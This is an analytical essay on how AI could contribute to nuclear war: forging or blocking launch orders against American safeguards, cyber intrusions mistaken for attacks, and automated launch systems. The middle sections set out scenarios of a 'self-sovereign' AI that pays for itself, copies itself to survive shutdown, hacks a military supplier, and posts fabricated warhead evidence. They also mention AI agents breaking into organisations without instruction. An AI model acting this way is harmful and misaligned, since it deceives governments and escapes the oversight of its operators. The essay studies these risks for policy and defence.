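Faulty parts would be worse than late ones. Stoutland warns of supply-chain attacks in which a component with a hidden defect enters a nuclear system and fails under particular conditions. Stuxnet is a partial precedent, because Iran's engineers spent years running centrifuges without knowing that the malware was wearing them out. Such a defect threatens the requirement that the weapons always work. To set off a warhead, it would also have to defeat safety mechanisms designed to keep the warhead inert when something else goes wrong.

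There is no public case of a hacker interfering with a nuclear launch system. The best-known failure, in which the US Air Force lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, came from faulty hardware. Governments would have strong reasons to conceal a successful intrusion, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

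## Whether a launch order could be forged or blocked

As far as the public record shows, an AI agent or a human hacker inside an American nuclear command network could launch a missile only if the crews who control the weapons accepted a false order as the President's and carried it out. Blocking a real order would be easier, because the attacker wouldn't have to convince anyone.

### What stands between a message and a launch

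Crews and staff rely first on launch authentication, the codes and procedures that show whether an order comes from the lawful authority. A forger could try to convince staff at the Pentagon and Strategic Command that they are hearing from the President, or convince crews that a message comes from the staff.

An AI imitation of the President's voice would not be enough to forge a launch order, because the President has to give codes from his card. According to Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, the President's authorization code allegedly exists only in physical form. If so, an intruder could search every computer without finding it. The crews check the message against sealed authenticators, which hold codes handed out beforehand. Hays describes these codes as time-sensitive, so a copy of an old order should not work.

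Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. Analysts believe only the highest levels of command hold these codes and that crews receive them along with the order. The officers in a missile control center do not have all the codes needed to launch, so a forger would have to supply the missing ones.

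The remaining safeguards depend on people. Under the two-person rule, two authorized operators must each confirm an order and act on it. Split knowledge means nobody knows enough to complete a critical step alone. Separate crews also check each other. Five control centers share a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. Each has primary control of about ten, and another center monitors its commands. According to long-published accounts, two centers normally have to agree before the missiles will launch. Officers must turn the launch keys by hand, but the keys only send an electronic command, so an attacker who could imitate that command would not need them.

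These human checks are also weaker against a perfect forgery than they appear. Crews train to carry out a valid order promptly, and they are responsible for confirming that it is authentic, not for judging whether it is wise. If the forged codes match, requiring a second officer to agree may add little protection.

Other states have different safeguards, most of them secret. British submarine crews, for example, do not need a code from London.

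### Why an order is easier to block than to forge

American officials use "positive control" for the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered, and "negative control" for the requirement that they never go off otherwise. The two can conflict. When technicians service a Minuteman missile, they fit extra pins or set switches by hand to keep it from launching. Borja points out that the Air Force could leave these safeguards in place every day, which would make a remote launch much harder. A team would then have to visit every silo before a real launch, which would take minutes to hours, but the United States wants to be able to launch within minutes of a warning.

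The same conflict makes blocking an order easier than forging one. A forged order has to pass every safeguard, while a real one fails if any necessary step goes wrong. Authentication adds to this problem because crews should reject a message that does not match their codes, even if it is a real presidential order that a faulty machine garbled. In 2015 tests of new terminals for sending nuclear orders by satellite, some emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted, although no one was attacking the system.

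The main protection against blocking is to send the order by several routes. To illustrate, an attacker with a 50% chance of cutting each of three independent routes would have a one in eight chance of cutting all three. Real routes may share equipment at either end, which would make it easier to cut them all. Classified procedures also allow a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post to take over directing nuclear operations. This makes it harder to stop an order by cutting off the President, though it could also give a forger more people to impersonate.

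An attacker could do serious damage by blocking orders to only part of a nuclear force. Deterrence depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, as Sam Winter-Levy explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Delaying launch orders to land-based missiles for half an hour might be enough for an incoming strike to destroy them in their silos. Missile submarines can wait to retaliate. Each British one carries a letter from the Prime Minister with instructions in case all communication is lost, so cutting off London would not necessarily prevent retaliation. No public evidence suggests that American submarines carry similar letters.

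An expert interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative thought states were much more likely to disrupt or disable an opponent's nuclear systems than to cause a launch. States' motives support this view as much as the difficulty of causing a launch does, because a state at war might badly want to prevent its enemy from launching missiles but would rarely want to cause a launch.

Blocking a launch order could still lead to a launch indirectly. Page Stoutland told Heeley that, according to some of the literature, a leader who doubts that the weapons will work has a reason to strike first. Scholars disagree about how strong this effect is. The roundtable *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes the field as full of contradictory assumptions, including about whether uncertainty over cyber weaknesses makes leaders strike early or hold back.

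### The fifty missiles of 2010

On October 23, 2010, the control centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of America's land-based nuclear missiles at the time. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The crews could see only that the missiles were "down", and security cameras at the silos confirmed that none had launched.

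The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials found no sign of hacking and ruled out any chance of an accidental launch. The Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010).

In a later account, Borja cites an analysis that traced the fault to one badly seated circuit card in one control center's computer. The centers take turns communicating on a shared channel, and the card jammed it for all five. The missiles could still have received orders by radio from the airborne launch system, which is presumably why the Air Force was confident that it could use them. The ground centers normally send a continuous signal that prevents the missiles from obeying the aircraft, but they could not send it during the outage. If someone had reproduced the aircraft's launch command, the crews on the ground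 could not have blocked it.

So the backup preserved the ability to launch when ordered, but left one fewer safeguard against an unauthorized launch. An attacker would still have needed a working imitation of the launch command, and there is no evidence that anyone had one or even knew about the outage while it lasted.

A loose card had caused similar trouble in 1998. Investigators recommended changes then, but the Air Force never made some of them. In its report on the 2010 outage, the Air Force concluded that the missing changes might have prevented the outage or made it less serious. It spent more than $10 million on fixes in 2011.

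The incident is good evidence that a small fault can cut off many missiles at once. An attacker who could cause such a fault deliberately would block orders sent from the ground. The incident is much weaker evidence that anyone could forge an order.

### One decision and many computers

Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, points out that a single decision by the President sets off many "cyber-buttons", the computers that must work before a weapon can reach its target. Some of them encode and transmit the order. A guidance computer in each missile stores several possible targets, and the control center selects which one to use.

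An attacker could tamper with any of these computers, but this would mostly help someone trying to block an order. Nearly any failure could block an order, while forging one requires particular computers to go wrong in a particular way. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) are more concerned with AI's effects on human decisions than with forged orders.

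James Gosler, who worked for many years at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that nobody could any longer call complex components free of vulnerabilities. Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2011) give a mathematical reason, which is that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it contains a flaw. The developer is at a disadvantage even when nobody knows where the flaws are, because an attacker needs to find only one of them and the developer has to find them all.

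Testing does not solve the problem, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the states a device can be in. A device with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to other Sandia National Laboratories slides, "all bets are off" if even one bit differs from what the designers expected.

The mathematics applies to arbitrary programs, but engineers can make a device simple enough to prove that it never enters a forbidden state. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes Sandia's work on verifying weapon controls that are simple but have grave consequences if they fail. Sandia also designed its own processor for the locks on weapons. An engineer on the project told Sandia Lab News that it was built for small, safety-critical systems rather than for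 "blazing speed." For more complex software, *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, recommends designing it to be testable from the start.

Gosler's conclusion therefore applies much more strongly to the networks that carry orders than to a well-made lock at the end of them. But even a proof about the lock's software assumes that the chip is the one the engineers designed and that nobody has leaked the unlock code. Outsiders also can't tell how many NC3 components are as simple as the lock.

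### New equipment for old

Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, told Heeley that taking control of a nuclear arsenal from outside fifty or sixty years ago would have been "like hacking a typewriter". American generals have often said that the age of their equipment helps keep it secure. In 2016, some of it was more than 50 years old and used eight-inch floppy disks.

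Borja thinks this confidence is misplaced. Criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppy disks in 1989, even though a floppy disk holds little data and a computer does not automatically run what is on it. Old systems may also be less isolated than their owners think. Military testers examined some decades-old systems that were widely believed to be safe, and found later technical updates that were not in the original security plan and might give an attacker a way in. AI further weakens the argument that age makes these systems safe, as Claude Mythos Preview showed when it found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. But OpenBSD's code is public, and a model cannot search missile software unless someone gives it the code or steals the code for it.

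The newer equipment has weaknesses too. The United States is replacing the whole Minuteman system, including its control centers, with Sentinel, and is also updating command networks. Borja expects the military to use more commercial components as it modernizes. Companies in several countries may design, make and assemble these parts, and a hidden feature in a part is almost impossible to detect. In 2018, the Defense Department's inspector general found that some military space programs had not followed all the procedures for guarding against such tampering. Those programs included the infrared warning satellites and the satellite terminals that had garbled messages in 2015.

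Commercial software also needs frequent updates, while missiles are supposed to stay on alert. The Air Force plans maintenance weeks or months ahead, and if a missile has an important target, planners may first have to assign that target to another missile. Known flaws will therefore probably stay unpatched longer in missile systems than in office computers. This matters more now that AI agents can quickly turn a published flaw into a working attack. Hays sees particular danger where old equipment connects to new, because the designers of the older part did not anticipate what the newer part might send it.

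In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and had mostly gone undetected. The office confirmed that the study included nuclear weapon systems but did not say whether testers had taken control of any of those.

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that engineers helped prevent a catastrophe by keeping software out of the most critical functions. She wants future systems to avoid unnecessary complexity and use less technology. Modernized systems can still follow this approach. Most errors in safety-critical software arise in the design phase, when they are also cheapest to fix, and a new missile system gives engineers a chance to build security in. Keeping old equipment does not guarantee safety, since a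 2010-era control center with old hardware and a known fault lost contact with 50 missiles.

### A bet on the absence of flaws

In an article for The Conversation in May 2026, the nuclear researcher Thomas Fraise argued that nobody can check whether nuclear systems are free of exploitable flaws, so anyone who relies on this is making a bet. Outsiders have no access to the systems, while insiders face the problem Gosler described and have to judge how the parts work together as well as whether each one is sound. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

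Insiders can check some of it. In 2010, President Obama ordered an assessment of how vulnerable the land-based missiles were to cyberattack, and the results are still classified. Three years later, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that nobody had yet fully inspected the rest of the arsenal. In 2017, the board called for annual tests against the most capable kind of attacker. The government may since have done all this in secret. But the public record supports Fraise to the extent that the people best placed to find flaws had not finished checking for them decades after computers entered the arsenal.

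Even if nobody can show that a system is free of flaws, an attacker may not be able to find one, reach it and use it to launch a missile. Borja lists many weaknesses in the land-based force but concludes that none of them would by itself let an attacker retarget a missile and launch it. She attributes this to the layers of security and the secrecy. She also warns that an attacker would face much lower barriers with help from an insider, even one who did not realize they were helping.

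No state is known to have launched a nuclear weapon on a forged order, but the historical record can't show how likely that is either. If the yearly chance had been constant since 1960, the absence of such a launch would be strong evidence only against a chance above about 4%. It would fit a yearly chance of one in a hundred about as well as one in a million. For most of those years, attackers also had no AI agents.

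Fraise's argument is a good reason for governments to keep looking for flaws and to avoid policies that would be disastrous if a flaw existed. The argument includes no estimate of how likely a forged launch is.

### Multiplying the steps

A made-up example shows which steps matter most. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of getting into an office network and, from there, a 0.1 chance of crossing to the isolated command network. The chance that a false order then passes authentication is 0.01, and the chance that crews act on it is 0.05. All four numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The chance of a launch is

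P = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000045

or 4.5 in 100,000. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Invented case | Entry | Crossing | Authentication | Crews act | Launches per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Entry is certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Crossing is easier | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 22.5 |

Making entry to the office network certain barely changes the result, because entry was already likely. Raising the chance of crossing from there into the command network to 0.5 multiplies the result by five. AI agents have made most of their measured progress at taking over ordinary networks, so further progress there would add little to the risk of a forged launch order. A new connection between an office network and a command network could add much more, even if hacking skills didn't improve.

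Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. People often estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent, but the answer can be badly wrong when one cause affects several steps.

An insider can make both crossing and passing authentication more likely. Suppose an insider helps in 1 of every 100 attempts, raising the chance of crossing to 0.9 and of passing authentication to 0.5, while the other numbers stay the same. Averaged over all attempts, the chance of crossing rises only from 0.1 to 0.108, and the chance of passing authentication from 0.01 to about 0.015. Multiplying those averages gives about 7 launches in 100,000 attempts. The correct answer is about 25, because the attempts that get across are more likely than average to have an insider, who also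 helps with the codes.

Several safeguards can fail together, as they did in March 2022 when India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no nuclear warhead and hurt nobody. According to Indian defense sources cited by Korda, starting the launch should have required someone to bypass a series of software locks and insert two manual keys. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then human error, and discharged several officers. The missile was apparently part of an exercise or demonstration, so people might have had a legitimate reason to open more than one lock.

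Dependence between steps can also help the defender. An intruder who trips an alarm while crossing to the command network alerts the staff, who may change the codes or warn the crews before any false order arrives. This also limits what an attacker gains from running thousands of cheap agents. Repeated attempts can make entry nearly certain, but each failure closer to the weapons makes the next attempt harder.

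A launch order in a calm period would surprise the crews, and they might call to ask about it. They would believe the same order much more readily during a confrontation with Russia, with forces already on alert. If the chance that crews acted on it rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the result in the example would rise tenfold, to 45 in 100,000, even if the attacker were no more skilled.

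## Starting a nuclear crisis without entering launch systems

An outsider could raise the risk of nuclear war by changing what leaders believe, without entering a launch system. The outsider would not have to get a forged launch order past codes and crews, because a frightened leader could issue a real one with valid codes. AI agents already have some of the skills needed, such as breaking into ordinary networks.

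### How an intrusion could look like the start of a war

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces. Acton was writing about hacking by governments, but an AI agent could cause the same mistakes.

The victim of a hack may blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the hacking, but it might have felt pressure to decide faster if Iraq had had nuclear weapons.

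Spying can also look like an attack. Malware that copies files may enter a network through the same flaw as malware that shuts it down, and in a crisis experts may not have time to tell them apart. Even if they establish that the malware only spies, someone could still attack through the same flaw until it is fixed.

Finally, malware may spread further than its makers intended. Stuxnet, for example, spread far beyond Natanz. Code planted in a network for conventional forces could reach one that also serves nuclear forces. Hackers can rarely test for this beforehand, because they would need a complete map of the victim's connections.

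Shared equipment makes all three mistakes more dangerous. The infrared satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles and support missile defenses. Acton imagines a war in which the United States wrongly decides that Russia is hacking its early-warning system. American leaders might infer that Russia wanted to weaken their missile defenses before a nuclear strike. American policy at the time he wrote explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on early-warning systems.

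*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* also finds that entangled networks raise the risk of accidental escalation, but it describes attacks that undermine trust in data as the most dangerous kind. Operators can tell something is wrong when a radar screen goes blank, but they may not notice a false reading.

A leader who fears losing the country's nuclear weapons could respond without an all-out launch, by threatening to use them, moving mobile missiles out of their bases, or firing a few to scare the enemy into backing down. Acton thinks this fear is already acute in China, Russia and Pakistan, and probably in North Korea. It may arise even without an intrusion. Because a skilled attack might leave no trace, a state that believes its enemy has excellent hackers could suspect one without any evidence, or blame sabotage when a worn-out part fails. Published results on AI hacking probably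 strengthen such suspicions.

### How two false alarms spread and ended

On November 9, 1979, data from a training tape got into NORAD's live warning computers. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters for bombers and land-based missiles showed a large Soviet attack. The same computers fed all these screens, so command centers that seemed to confirm each other were repeating one error. Fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack.

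On September 26, 1983, sunlight and clouds caused a sensor error in the Soviet missile warning system. Its satellites falsely indicated that the United States had launched five long-range missiles, and the warning reached the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He did not report an attack, and later received an official reprimand for not following procedure.

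*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that if Petrov had believed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have had reason to launch. Although they would have had very little time, their ground radars could still have contradicted the satellites, so a launch was a real danger but not certain.

In both cases, people dismissed the warning after comparing it with something the error had not affected. In 1979 they checked the original sensor data, and in 1983 Petrov relied on his belief that a nuclear war would probably start with more than five missiles. Someone faking an attack would know to show more missiles, but they would also have to fool satellites and radars at the same time, which means breaking into the early-warning system itself.

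An outsider would find it much easier to fake evidence of a smaller move, such as warheads arriving at a base near a border, than to fake a missile attack. Analysts learn about such moves partly from photographs, intercepted messages and public sources, and they may never be able to tell whether the evidence is real. A false missile warning ends when no missiles arrive, as Acton points out, but a suspicion of hacking or hidden warheads can last for the whole crisis.

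### An AI as the third party

A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately brings about. The term also covers cases where a third party makes an existing crisis between them worse. In most of the literature, the third party is a smaller nuclear state, an ally of one of the two states, or a terrorist group, and it expects to gain from the conflict. Sometimes it wants only a crisis. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa's apartheid government planned to reveal its secret nuclear weapons if it was losing a war, hoping that Western powers would step in to help.

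Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that C could now be an AI. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear strategy, published the argument in September, after AI agents had broken into several real organizations that summer without being told to. Earlier work on catalytic war had considered AI mainly as a tool that people use. Panda describes a "self-sovereign" AI, which earns the money to pay for its own computing and keeps running without human involvement. If its original operator lost interest or tried to stop it, it could continue running elsewhere.

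Such an AI need not want a war, and Panda expects that a reasonably well-aligned one would not. It might want more computing power, or an advantage over a rival AI. In pursuing these goals, it could hack into sensitive systems, make fake videos or pay people to do things that alarm a government. Panda stresses that the AI may never interact with a nuclear system. He distinguishes this danger from a state losing control of AI it has built into its own nuclear forces.

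In one of his scenarios, the AI runs an anonymous account where it analyzes B's missile program from public sources, and readers assume a person writes it. The analysis is right for a long time, so journalists cite it and A's intelligence agencies quietly follow it. During a crisis, the AI posts false but consistent evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's analysts trust the account and conclude that they would have less warning of an attack, so A puts its forces on higher alert.

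Panda ends the scenario there, but the next steps could be worse. A's alert is real, and B can see it with its own satellites. If B responds by moving its warheads out of storage, the original claim becomes roughly true and A can confirm it independently, so the crisis can escalate after the first step without either government believing anything false.

He does not explain why the AI would publish the false report. Money would be reason enough if subscriptions to the account paid for the AI's computing, since an alarming scoop in a crisis would attract readers.

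Panda also warns of an intrusion that nobody can attribute. Suppose an AI breaks into a military supplier in country A to use its computers, while A and country B are already close to war. A's security staff find the intruder but cannot tell who sent it. A suspects B, which has the strongest apparent motive, and B's denial cannot clear it because a guilty government would deny it too. Panda points out that even if A learns the intruder is an AI, frightened leaders may believe that B controls it. A might then cut network connections or hack B in return, and B would see those actions as unprovoked.

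In most of Panda's other scenarios, the AI interferes more directly. It could pay criminals or militias to start violence on a disputed border between nuclear states A and B, or send false messages from A to B over a poorly protected line. It could also draw in an ally that A has promised to defend. If A and B were competing to regulate advanced AI in ways that threatened the computers this AI runs on, it might set off a crisis between them as a distraction.

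Panda's definition is slightly too narrow for some of these cases. An AI that hires a militia to provoke A and B is a third party in the traditional sense, because it is trying to cause the crisis. An AI that breaks into a supplier for computing power acts deliberately but has no stake in the conflict, so the result is closer to the accidental escalation Acton describes. Deterrence might work on an AI that weighs the consequences of a crisis for itself, but cannot work on one that does not know it is causing a crisis.

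### Whether an AI could pay for itself

Panda takes his definition from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who list four conditions. The AI must work without human oversight, earn and spend its own money, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when its circumstances change. It can pay for itself when

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C_op is its operating cost over the same period, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. To survive efforts to shut it down, it also has to start new copies faster than others can remove them.

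Qu and colleagues cite a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that made around $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The figures come from different systems and the second is anecdotal, but they suggest that a cheap agent could come close to breaking even.

Partial versions of self-sovereign agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Special hardware can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who started it. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. As of April 2026, they knew of no fully self-sovereign agent.

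Part of their reason for doubt is out of date. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. The best agent had produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. But an agent cannot copy Fable to a new computer, because Anthropic runs the model and can close the agent's account. To be hard to shut down, an agent would need a model whose weights anyone can download, and the best of those are some months behind.

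Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and regulators can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Panda's analyst scenario requires only one such agent, but that agent would have to stay in business for a long time to build its reputation. Agents also still make errors that accumulate over long projects.

The intrusion scenario depends much less on self-funding. An agent running on a company's account could cause the same confusion in a single night. It took days to find out that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The first AI to worsen a nuclear crisis may well be funded by someone else, although self-funding makes an agent harder to stop and leaves no sponsor for governments to hold responsible.

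### What governments could check

The analyst scenario also requires A to rely heavily on one anonymous account. Panda concedes that it works only if A has no equally good AI that could catch the fabrication. A large intelligence agency would have satellites, intercepted communications and perhaps informants at the base, and it would have reason to distrust a dramatic claim that matched none of its other evidence.

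But these checks have gaps. Acton notes that no practical number of high-resolution satellites in low orbit could watch one place continuously, and warheads can be hidden in a truck or a bunker. A smaller nuclear state has fewer satellites and may depend more on public sources.

A made-up example shows how much the account's record matters. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 5% chance that B has moved warheads, and that the account is 20 times as likely to report a move when one has happened as when none has. If the account reports a move, they should raise the chance to about 51%. If a satellite that would miss a real move half the time then detects nothing, the chance falls only to about 34%. The analysts' arithmetic is correct, but they based the factor of 20 on years of honest reports, which cannot show whether the account would lie in a crisis.

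Governments can protect themselves by looking for evidence when an anonymous source makes a claim, without counting the claim itself as evidence. They can also ask the other side directly, if both sides trust the communication line. AI can cause trouble between nuclear powers even when no outside party is involved, as *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues in the case of a report about a Chinese ship.

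### Whether leaders would act

History gives some reason to think leaders would hold back. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 looked like attacks already under way, but they did not lead to a launch. An anonymous report or an unexplained intrusion is much weaker evidence of an attack. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with India, even though India struck infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

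However, Panda's argument requires only that a leader respond to a blog post with a modest step, such as raising the alert level, rather than a missile launch, and that this step alarm the other side. Leaders take such steps fairly readily because they seem cautious and reversible. In 1979, for example, aircraft took off before anyone had finished checking the warning.

The weakest step is the one from a serious crisis to the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have come through several crises without a nuclear strike, and an AI that started another crisis would have little control over how it ended. A crisis can still make other failures more dangerous, since officers who are tired and whose forces are on alert may be less willing than Petrov was to assume that a warning is false.

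### What RAND says an AI would need

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy, asked in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes three routes to nuclear war from the study:

- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of nuclear decisions.
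- AI deceives the people who make those decisions. The study distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated sensor data.
- AI gains unauthorized control, most likely through computer networks and at some future time when nuclear safeguards are weak.

The study treats these three things as separate routes, so an AI that deceived a president would not also need access to the missiles. The Sociable instead presents all three as necessary.

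RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. He lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
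3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people

An AI that only started a nuclear war would need much less. In Panda's scenarios it does not want to kill anyone, controls no weapons and would probably stop working if the war destroyed its data centers. It needs only enough of the third ability to mislead people or at least leave them unsure who is responsible.

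The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND's study treats deception and unauthorized control as serious dangers, and finds them less than existential only because people would probably survive a nuclear winter. RAND's conclusion is therefore about how many people would die in a nuclear war, and gives little reason to think AI couldn't help start one.

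### Easier to start, harder to control

Starting a crisis is much easier than forging a launch order. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* states that the difficulty of secretly controlling NC3 from a distance "cannot be overstated", whereas someone who wants to mislead a government can use a public website or an ordinary supplier's network.

Deception is also easier to practice than hacking a nuclear network. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* points out that nobody can test an attack on such a network without risking an accidental war, so the attacker can never be confident that it will work. An AI, by contrast, can test false identities and fake videos on the public every day and learn from the results.

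An outsider who uses a false report to start a crisis gives up control over what follows. A forged order that passed every check would launch particular missiles, but two governments would decide how to respond to a false report, and they may calm down, investigate or ignore it. That uncertainty is a serious drawback for a terrorist who wants a war, but it would not deter an AI that is only looking for computing power or subscribers, because that AI is not trying to control the outcome.

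An AI is probably more likely to contribute to a nuclear war by provoking a crisis than by entering launch systems, although nobody has measured either probability. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that governments will keep launch decisions in human hands, but warns that AI could make those humans more likely to miscalculate. Kimball also thinks that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. He wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation so that leaders have more time to find out whether a report was false or who was behind an intrusion.

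## Handing launch authority to machines

A machine could launch nuclear weapons without hacking anything if a government gave it the authority to fire them without human approval. There is no public evidence that any machine has this authority today, but the Soviet Union came close to granting it during the Cold War.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, describe how it worked:

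1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed the leaders were dead too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Somebody therefore had to activate Perimeter, and the official in the bunker still had to launch the missiles. Between those two steps, the system determined who had launch authority. Perimeter was a fail-deadly system, meaning one that retaliates, or permits retaliation, if the leadership is destroyed or cut off. The letters on British missile submarines serve the same purpose without a computer.

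On this account, Perimeter responded to explosions rather than missiles, so the false satellite alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 would not have triggered it. But a single terrorist bomb in Moscow could have met both conditions by exploding on Soviet soil and killing the people at the other end of the link. The official in the bunker might then have had the authority to start a nuclear war without knowing who had attacked.

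It is less clear how much freedom that official had to refuse, or what has happened to the system since. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on Russian nuclear policy, speaks of it in the present tense in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, where he says only one country has an automated decision system. If Russia still runs Perimeter, outsiders do not know whether its conditions are the same or whether anyone has added AI to it.

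### Why a state might automate retaliation

The Soviet motive was fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order a response. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American analysts, argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system based on AI. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were leaving presidents too little time to react.

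Some states have far less time than the United States to assess an incoming missile. During the war of May 2025, India fired cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No leader can consult anyone in that time. Su and colleagues think the episode gave Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

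But short warning times do not necessarily require a machine that launches on warning. A system like Perimeter acts only after nuclear weapons have exploded, so a leader who trusts it to retaliate can wait when a warning looks doubtful, which could make a crisis safer. This benefit depends on enough missiles and communication links surviving the first strike, and missile submarines already give the states that have them much the same assurance.

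McGuire instead attributes the Russian system to leaders who did not trust their own people to use the weapons. American presidents generally expect officers to obey a launch order, so he thinks the United States would gain little from automation and take on substantial risk. The Russian system still needs an official to act, which doesn't fit his explanation perfectly, but finding a few reliable people for a bunker may be easier than relying on a whole chain of command.

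States can also delegate launch authority to people, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. But a dictator who worries about coups may see a machine as safer than a general.

The last motive is to make threats more credible. If two states can destroy each other, either one's threat to use nuclear weapons first is partly a threat to commit suicide, so the other may not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, as long as the other driver sees it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system could work the same way, because a computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear strike into account unless someone programs it to.

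### Testing automated threats on British politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz worry about this third motive in their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Perimeter was for defense, but they think a state could use automation to keep territory it had just seized. They base this on three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

All three used the same imaginary crisis. In 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a version in which he does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has ignored this warning.

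This explicit threat came in two versions: one in which people would decide whether to launch, and one in which Russia's AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

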